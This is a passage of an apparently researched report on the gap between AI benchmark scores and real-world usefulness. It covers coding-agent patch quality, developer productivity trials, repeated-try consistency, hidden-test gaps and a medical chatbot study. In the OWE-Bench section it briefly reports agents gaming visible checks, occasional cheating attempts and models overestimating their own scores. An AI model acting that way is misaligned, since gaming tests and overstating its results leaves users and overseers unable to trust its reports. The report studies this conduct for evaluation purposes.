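METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks that projects normally run on every pull request. METR thinks better prompts and other elicitation methods would probably resolve many of the complaints about quality and project standards.

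An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that code that passes tests is ready to merge. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 issues from METR's trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found that none could be merged without changes.

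Only four of those 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, although the researchers had spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, mainly those about testing and submitting its work correctly. Three also had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. This was a small sample from one model, and METR warned that project-specific prompts might have produced better results. The tasks were also larger than in the later study. Human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in that study.

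A rejected patch could still be useful. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing patch mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent per issue. The estimates are rough, and the staff didn't maintain the projects.

Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, tested the effect of instructions more directly. They turned the written rules of the 12 SWE-bench projects into 823 automatic checks and gave the benchmark's 500 problems to four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In one version, they gave the agents a link to the project's rules and told them to read the rules first. The agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. They tried to open the rules in only 29% of runs and retrieved at least some of the text in 13%.

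In the other version, the researchers put the rules in a file on the agent's machine, and the agents opened it in 92% of runs. Compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points on average, closing about a fifth of the shortfall, and the share of problems solved barely changed. The gain was much larger for some rules, such as the conventions for recording changes, where compliance went from about 60% to nearly 90%. But even with the file, the agents followed fewer than a third of the applicable rules on AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing that an AI tool had helped.

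These figures are not a rejection rate. About half the violations in successful runs were in how the agent worked, such as not running the full tests before recording a change, and a maintainer reading the patch would not see them. Luna and Flash are also cheaper models, and stronger ones might follow the rules better. Still, Truong and colleagues give good evidence that supplying the missing instructions fixes only part of the problem.

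Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models from 2026. The closest substitute is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write down what would make them refuse a patch. Each model's prompt includes the project's guidelines on testing and style. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and a patch that meets them all earns credit for further points of quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

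One task requires adding a function that prints warnings and using it wherever the program prints one. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 regularly used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is identical today, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the code.

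Opus 4.8 could almost certainly have written the accepted version if a reviewer had asked for it in a single comment. In that sense, the model had the capability and lacked only the feedback. But an experienced colleague would have seen the problem without being told, and working out what a project needs from an incomplete request is itself a skill. If a maintainer has to point out each such problem, using the agent also takes up the maintainer's time.

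Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria and larger tasks that depend more on such unstated requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, a drop of about 9 points. Gemini 4 Argon dropped about 21 points, from 47.5% to 26.3%. Because the drops differ so much, no standard correction would turn the old scores into the new ones. Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject, and the benchmark relies partly on AI graders applying the maintainers' criteria, so it can't replace a review by the maintainers.

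### What a newcomer doesn't know

Human programmers struggle with missing context too. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with METR's own maintainers. One issue was a program that crashed because a folder didn't exist. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both fixes were mergeable. On a harder issue, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor took 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before it could be merged.

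Another job was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 93. The three models that Kwa and colleagues tried, all from 2024, failed in about 30 attempts. The task was trivial if measured by the maintainer's time, but the failure is less surprising if the contractor's time is the measure. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

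The time ratings for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR's usual time horizons are based on how long tasks take people new to the code, so the 50-minute and 8-minute horizons for Claude Sonnet 4.5 aren't on the same scale.

Context also affects how people judge patches. Different maintainers' scores for the same patches correlated at 88 to 91%, while contractors' scores correlated at only 50 to 60%. A company that hires outsiders to grade an agent's work will probably get less reliable grades.

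### A standard that moves

METR also warned that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its own maintainers. If an AI system will also maintain the code, it may matter less that humans find its style tedious to read.

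Maintainers have become more defensive about AI contributions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes projects that require contributors to disclose AI use or forbid it, and GitHub now lets maintainers limit how many pull requests one user can have open. Many of the reasons for labelling a pull request as slop are subjective, including that a change "looks AI to me". METR's reviewers didn't know where the patches came from, so METR's study largely leaves out this resistance, which an agent's user may well meet in practice.

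Even so, open-source projects accept a lot of agents' work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives average acceptance rates from 45% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. These rates are well above the unadjusted 23% that METR's figures imply, perhaps because people choose which jobs to give an agent and can correct its work before a maintainer decides. For bug fixes, the closest match to the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the rates range from 42% for Copilot to 82% for Codex.

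## Coding assistants at work: more code, but how much more software

Once a maintainer accepts an agent's code, someone still has to combine it with other changes, release it and get people to use it. Researchers have studied how much of the speed of AI coding remains after these steps by looking at the developers and companies that use it.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they planned to do, averaging two hours each. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers had described the tasks before the toss, splitting a task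 in two or writing longer code could not make AI look more productive.

When they could use AI, the developers mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

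Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. These included the size of the projects, which averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers' expertise, which left the AI less to add.

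Developers with AI also wrote 47% more lines of code for jobs of the same expected length. Since they took 19% longer, they produced roughly a quarter more lines per hour, so a manager who measured productivity by lines of code would have concluded that AI sped them up.

The trial covered a few experts working on mature projects with tools that are now long out of date. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models might speed up the same people.

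### Why the follow-up was hard to read

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In an update on 24 February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

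METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were missing. More developers now refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

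A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back some of their jobs. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take 20 hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to two hours each but doesn't help with the others. AI would save 90 of the 200 hours, or 45%. If the developer submits only the five jobs that AI doesn't help with, the trial would show no saving.

Timing had also become harder because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and they struggled to say how long the agent's job had taken them. METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data, using deliberately high values to estimate the effect of the missing jobs and developers. It finds a 20% speedup,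 which it presents as an illustration, not a best guess.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, but people judge their own speed badly. The median respondent to a survey METR (2026) published in May reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

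METR is considering a design in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers could then no longer withhold the tasks that suit AI best, but recruiting people to work without AI would be even harder.

### A company that ordered a doubling

Researchers can use company records to study developers' work without asking anyone to give up AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, just over twice as many.

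Other changes at the company over the same months may explain part of the increase. Developers had started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting, then subtracted the change among developers whose use of AI had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12% came at once, and the rest built up with use.

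The size of that effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. But longer pull requests may just contain wordier code, and He and colleagues could not measure what the added code achieved.

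The number of pull requests across the company grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Because volume also grew, about four times as many pull requests a month received no written comment from a human reviewer.

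Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes did not rise. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but it is weak evidence about slower damage. People who read less of the code have fewer chances to notice a mistake, and they often fix a bug without reverting the change that caused it. He and colleagues say they can't rule out more defects, incidents or maintenance work.

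*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites more worrying figures from Faros AI, an analytics company that tracks 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Bugs per developer would be expected to rise if everyone wrote more code, but incidents are counted per pull request, so their growth is harder to explain by higher output.

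The company that He and colleagues studied also had unusually favorable conditions for AI tools. It did not limit spending on them, and its monthly bill for Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 per developer to $856 in nine months. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the gain was 12% and not statistically significant, which is consistent with the slowdown that METR measured on large, mature projects.

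### From lines of code to releases

A merged pull request is a step short of a release, a packaged version of a program with its own version number. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to release. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would have hidden part of the effect.

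The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the combined effect of all three on each stage of the work. A commit is a batch of changes that a developer saves together with a short description.

| Stage | Output compared with before AI |
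|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Both figures are sums of effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated separately, partly on different people, so they don't describe a typical developer. Some of the rise in commits may also come from developers adopting tools when they are about to be busy. Commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, which isn't an AI tool, although Docker may itself have made them more productive.

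The 30% could also be too low as a measure of new software, because a project that publishes a version every month makes 12 releases a year, however much goes into each one.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the new software. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months didn't rise. Total downloads of new Google Play apps and new Chrome extensions didn't rise either.

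The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching users, which may be slightly too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still have received at least ten ratings. The flat totals are better evidence that people aren't using much more new software, though a year may be too short for them to find it.

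### Why releases rise so much less than code

Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, of which 40 go on writing code and 60 on planning, reviewing, testing and everything else. If AI makes the writing three times as fast, the 40 hours become about 13 and the total falls to 73, a saving of about 27%. In general,

new time / old time = (1 − w) + w/s

where w is the share of the time spent writing code and s is how many times faster the writing becomes. The same team could now make about 36% more releases. Even if the writing took no time at all, the saving would be only 40%. And if reviewers needed ten extra hours to read the additional code, the 27% saving would shrink to 17%.

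This arithmetic can reconcile the figures from GitHub. If developers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and releases rose to 1.3 times their earlier number, writing code would have been about 36% of the work to begin with, which is believable. This is only a rough check, since a developer who makes twice as many commits may not be coding twice as fast.

Demirer and colleagues use a more general model, in which the output of each stage depends on the work arriving from the stage before and on the human effort available to deal with it. If the arriving work grows by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, output grows by a factor

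G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage relies on arriving work, and σ measures how easily extra arriving work can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. The model is simplified and fitted to just five numbers, but it captures how sharply the gains shrink.

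Agents did better at the middle stages than a model fitted to autocomplete predicts, probably because they also prepare commits and pull requests. As tools do more of the later work, the gap between code and releases may narrow.

An AI system's operational load includes the people and procedures between its code and the users. Unlike an aircraft's bomb load, it grows with the system's output, because every pull request an agent opens adds to a reviewer's work.

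### A weak model or a slow process

These results may mean that usable capability is lower than the test scores suggest, because the code needs so much checking and repair. Or they may mean that the model performs as well as it did in the tests, but the rest of the organisation limits its usefulness, as a poor airfield limits a good aircraft. A better model would help in the first case, but in the second it might only lengthen the queue for review.

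METR's first trial mostly supports the first reading. It counted the hours that developers themselves worked, so waiting for review can't explain why they were slower. But the model coded about as well as its benchmark results implied. METR later tried an agent on issues from the same projects, and the agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR considers that similar to the 50% success rate that the model's time horizon implied for one-hour tasks, though none of the patches METR reviewed was ready to merge.

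The two 2026 studies favour the second reading, since developers produced much more code but the gains shrank where the work depended on other people. For the tools of early 2026, that reading is probably most of the explanation. But the two readings overlap, because the time a reviewer needs depends partly on how much they can trust the code. Similarly, the runway at RAF Fairford was unsuitable for vertical landings both because it was asphalt and because the F-35B's exhaust is so hot.

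To separate them, researchers could time reviewers checking human and AI code of similar size and purpose, without telling them which is which. If both took equally long, the queue would come from volume alone. He and colleagues provide partial evidence. After adjusting for size, they found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, but needed no more rounds of revision than other pull requests. This increase is small compared with the tripling in volume. However, the study measured elapsed time rather than reviewers' effort, and the reviewers may have known which code was AI-written.

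A company could also keep the same model and give some randomly chosen teams more reviewers. If those teams released much more software, the process was limiting output. Changing the model while keeping the process fixed is harder to do with existing records. When He and colleagues tried to isolate the effects of three new models, they could not separate them from the effects of the company's use of AI, which was rising steeply as each model came out. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of Claude Code made many more commits after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, but the relevant test is whether their releases also rose.

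Records of how staff spend their time would help too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies keep such records for their researchers and review how well human oversight has worked. If the hours saved on writing code went into repairing it, the model would be the problem. If finished code that needed few repairs waited for approval, the company could gain more by changing how it reviews and releases software.

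## Succeeding once, succeeding every time, and succeeding on unseen conditions

How much checking an AI system's work needs depends on how often the system fails and whether anyone can predict when. A benchmark score can hide both, because it may count one good run out of several as a success or may be based only on cases the system could see while it worked.

### At least once, or every time

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on any one try, and the tries are independent. The chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

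1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that every try succeeds is

p^k

With p = 0.9 and eight tries, an agent is almost certain to succeed at least once, since its chance of failing all eight is one in 100 million. But it succeeds all eight times only 43% of the time. A tester could truthfully report nearly 100%, 90% or 43% for the same agent. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, the agent would need to succeed on 98.7% of single tries.

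Researchers usually write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k attempts and pass^k for the chance of succeeding in all k. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), a paper on evaluating AI agents for businesses, uses pass@k for the chance of succeeding every time, so two "pass@8" scores may measure different things.

Mehta cites earlier results for agents based on GPT-4, which succeeded 60% of the time on a single run but only 25% of the time on all eight of eight runs. The formula gives a much lower figure for eight runs, under 2% (0.6^8), because it assumes the same p for every task. In practice, some tasks are easy for an agent and others are impossible.

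GPT-5's average success rate on tasks of about two hours was about half. With p = 0.5, the formulas predict that it would succeed in all eight attempts on 0.4% of the tasks, and in at least one on 99.6%. In the METR results described earlier, these shares were about a third and two-thirds. GPT-5 is therefore much more consistent than its average suggests, but there are also many more tasks on which it fails every time.

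The simple formula does work with the average if the eight tries are different tasks picked at random. GPT-5 would have about a 0.4% chance of completing all eight correctly if each were a two-hour task. An agent can behave predictably on each task and still be almost certain to fail at least one in a week's work.

A high chance of at least one success is also useful only if the user can tell which try succeeded. If a program can check the answer, as it can for a password, eight tries that include one success may be as good as a single correct try. But if the agent writes eight summaries of a contract, somebody has to read the contract to find out which summary is right.

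### Easy questions, asked again

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout.

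Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each could answer correctly at least once in every family of questions. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the share of families it got right at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it got right every time.

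Most of the fall from about 97% to 86% comes from repetition, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at simple things, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Someone who uses a model only for text would probably see fewer of these failures.

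Rewording a question can change a model's answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested about 20 models on questions from standard benchmarks, using several wordings of each question. The table gives the results for the median model.

| Questions | Right in at least one wording | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 97.8% | 93.8% | 77.8% |
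| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 93.4% | 84.0% | 68.9% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 87.2% | 70.6% | 46.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76.6% | 49.3% | 18.5% |

On the school mathematics problems, 18% of the median model's correct answers became wrong in at least one other wording, and 64% of its wrong answers became right in at least one. The original wording did not systematically help or hurt the models, so the usual score is a reasonable average, but it overstates what people can rely on when they ask in their own words. The spread in the table also depends on how many wordings the researchers tried, because each extra wording gives a model another chance to succeed or fail.

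A language model can fail a question that it answered correctly a minute earlier, so it can succeed in an evaluation at tasks it can't do reliably, even before deployment makes them harder. The F-35B has no good equivalent of this problem, because if it is light enough to take off vertically today, it can do so tomorrow in the same weather.

### The 80% time horizon

Few people would delegate a task with only a 50% chance of success. METR publishes time horizons for 80% success as well as 50%. In February 2026, its estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR later lowered the 50% estimate to about 12 hours.

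The February figures differ by a factor of 14, while Kwa and colleagues had found factors of four to six for earlier models. A ratio this large means success falls very gradually as tasks get longer. On the curve that fits both figures, Opus 4.6 has a 58% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, even though its horizon is nearly two working days. METR had few tasks of that length, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

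The 80% horizon of 63 minutes is close to the 59-minute 50% horizon that METR had published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a year earlier. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% was therefore equivalent to losing about a year of progress here. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, the length of tasks that AI can complete reliably is growing about as fast as the 50% horizon, but from a much lower level.

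Kinniment and colleagues report that by November 2026, public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. Dividing that by 14 would give an 80% horizon of about two hours, but this is a guess, since the ratio varies between models and the tasks have changed.

Even an 80% horizon doesn't measure consistency, because it averages over different tasks. A model could reach it by always completing four tasks in five and never completing the fifth, or by having an 80% chance of completing each task.

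### Cases the agent could see

An agent may succeed every time on the cases it knows and still fail on new ones. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an agent's success carries over to new cases, using 26 engineering tasks such as speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and sizing the structure of concrete buildings. Mercor, which recruits specialists to write tests and training data for AI developers, found experts to write the tasks.

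The agent starts with a working but mediocre solution and, for most tasks, some cases to develop it on. It has 4 to 18 hours, depending on the task, and decides when to stop. A separate program then scores the final solution on the provided cases and on hidden ones. The hidden cases are meant to be ones an engineer would expect from the task description. On both sets, 0 is the starting solution's score and 100 is an estimate of what current technology can achieve.

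In one task, the agent writes a program that turns engineering drawings into three-dimensional models of parts. In Gemini 4 Argon's best attempt, the program rebuilt two of the example parts perfectly. On hidden parts of the same kinds, it got the outline of a flange wrong, scoring 0.14 out of 1, and replaced the leaning upright of a bracket with a short, straight block, scoring zero.

Cole and colleagues could score 21 of the tasks on both provided and hidden cases. Solutions scored 18 points higher on the provided cases, with a confidence interval from 16 to 19. The three strongest models scored 64 on the provided cases and 48 on the hidden ones, so a benchmark that used only the provided cases would have overstated their performance on the hidden ones by a third.

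The researchers also gave each model the log of its finished run and asked it to forecast its visible and hidden scores. The models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points. They overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average, partly because they also overestimated their visible scores. But even on the 14 tasks where they predicted their visible scores closely, they predicted a gap of 7 points and the actual gap was 20. An agent's own assessment that its work is ready is therefore weak evidence, at least on tasks like these.

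### When the gap nearly disappears

On nine of the tasks, the hidden cases came from the same source as the visible ones. On five of those nine, including chess puzzles, earthquake-wave simulation and the concrete buildings, visible scores were at most 3.1 points higher than hidden ones. A test can predict performance on new cases very well if its own cases are of the same kind.

Similar cases did not guarantee a small gap, though, since the average gap across all nine tasks was 10.6 points. Software was a particular problem, with one attempt in seven passing every visible check and then scoring zero on the hidden workloads. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, was supposed to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python programming language, but it tuned the practice programs instead of the software that runs them.

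The largest gaps, of 67 to 70 points, came from two tasks in which the hidden cases were deliberately different. The agent had to develop a method for detecting faulty bearings on machines it had no data from in one task, and a method for filling cloud gaps in satellite images of new regions in the other. Cole and colleagues give an average gap of 12 points without these two tasks. That figure is probably more useful when new cases will broadly resemble the old ones.

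These results fit the second premise of the aircraft comparison fairly well, because performance depended on the demands of the new conditions. However, nobody could have calculated the drop in performance in advance, as a planner can for an aircraft.

### Better for choosing than for predicting

Visible scores were still useful for comparing models, because the 14 models ranked in nearly the same order on visible cases as on hidden ones, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which had a 35-point gap between its visible and hidden scores and would have risen from eighth place to fifth if ranked by visible scores.

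Visible scores also helped to choose between attempts by the same model. Each model tried each task eight times. Picking the attempt with the best visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect choice. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model, averaged 54.6 across all 26 tasks and would have scored 68.3 if the best of its eight attempts had always been chosen. A customer who can judge only by the visible cases should expect to get part of that difference.

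More checking did not close the gap. Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour on finished solutions to two tasks, and told some of them to keep a change only if it did better on the provided cases. Those agents were about seven times as likely to return their original solution unchanged, but their hidden scores were no better. The extra checks used the same provided cases. Similarly, another hundred landings in a lightly loaded F-35B might never have revealed the fault that appeared on the Essex.

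Cheating doesn't explain much of the gap either, since the researchers found attempts at it in only 1.3% of runs. Most of the agents seem to have done the assigned work and misjudged how well it would carry over to unseen conditions.

The stated deadline also affected scores, even when agents did not reach it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher on the aircraft design when told it had eight hours instead of four, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour. A customer who sets a tight deadline may get worse work than the benchmark suggests, even if the agent never runs out of time.

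Cole and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden scores the "deployment gap". The name is slightly misleading, because the hidden cases are only a second test and nobody built the aircraft or the concrete buildings. Real use could bring conditions that neither set of cases includes. The tasks are also unusually hard, because the researchers rejected any on which a leading agent averaged two-thirds of the way to the maximum score, so the gap on routine engineering could be smaller.

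### Where the "37% gap" comes from

Companies that sell AI services often quote a much simpler figure, a 37% performance gap between laboratory benchmarks and real-world deployment. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* attributes the figure to Mehta's paper, which it describes as drawing on production data from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and other companies. Prefactor's *From Lab to Liability* attributes the same figure to a 2026 analysis by another company, Kili Technology.

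Mehta did not measure this gap, because the study did not follow any agent into use. Mehta ran six agents on 300 business tasks and asked 15 specialists to rate how ready the agents were for deployment. Mehta presents the ratings as evidence about "production success", but they are opinions about test results. Some of the study's other figures also need care. One agent has a success rate of 70.3% on single runs and 72.8% across eight runs, which is impossible on the same set of tasks. The eight-run figure comes from a sample of 60 tasks, which might explain the difference, but Mehta describes the increase as a drop.

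Mehta cites an AWS paper for the 37%, giving the correct title but the wrong authors. The paper, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), compares two ways of arranging AI agents. In one, a supervising agent divides the work among specialist agents. In the other, a single agent has all the tools and does all the work.

Shu and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios for each of three kinds of work. One language model played the customer, another made up the responses of the booking systems and other tools, and a third judged whether the agents had succeeded. The results below are from tests in which every agent being tested ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

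| Work | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Software development | 90% | 53% | 37 points |

The largest of the three differences, 37 percentage points, comes from 27 successes out of 30 against 16 out of 30. With so few scenarios, a rough 95% interval runs from 16 to 58 points. The single agent may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers wrote the marking criteria for teams and then adapted them.

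More importantly, both scores come from the same simulation. The paper has no production data, so it doesn't support the claim that agents do 37% worse once deployed. Some agents may well lose that much in real use, and the Epoch AI and OpenAI results described earlier are evidence of a gap. But a company that subtracts 37% from a benchmark score to plan a deployment is using the difference between two simulation scores to predict performance in production.

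Shu and colleagues found that the same model's success rate on the same jobs could rise from 53% to 90% when it ran as a team of agents instead of a single agent. A business that builds a good system of agents could therefore do better than a single-agent benchmark suggests. The system would be slower, though, since the team took an average of 169 seconds to reply to the user in the software scenarios, compared with 53 seconds for the single agent.

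## Medical AI: the model alone, the model with patients, and the model in a clinic

A deployed model's abilities depend on its users as well as on the software around it. Medicine has some of the clearest evidence of this because researchers have tested similar abilities with the model alone, with members of the public, and with professionals treating real patients.

### Chatbots and the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults, led from Oxford. Each participant worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each one, they named any medical conditions that seemed relevant and chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right response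 to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

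| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group named one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a response. About 43% of all participants' choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

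The fall from 95% to under 35% probably overstates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a longer answer had more chances to match. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may name many more. The choice of response is a fairer comparison, since models and participants had to pick one of the same five options. On that measure, the models averaged 56% alone and people using them reached at most 44%.

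### Where the conversations failed

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants. So on average, about 26 percentage points of the fall came from conversations in which the model never mentioned one. At least another 34 points came from participants who left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Others narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause.

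The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants did only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

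Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). That is true of these models, but it may understate their shortcomings. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors learn to ask about them. A written exam can't test this skill if the question already contains all the symptoms.

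Exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did with the models. The researchers picked 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

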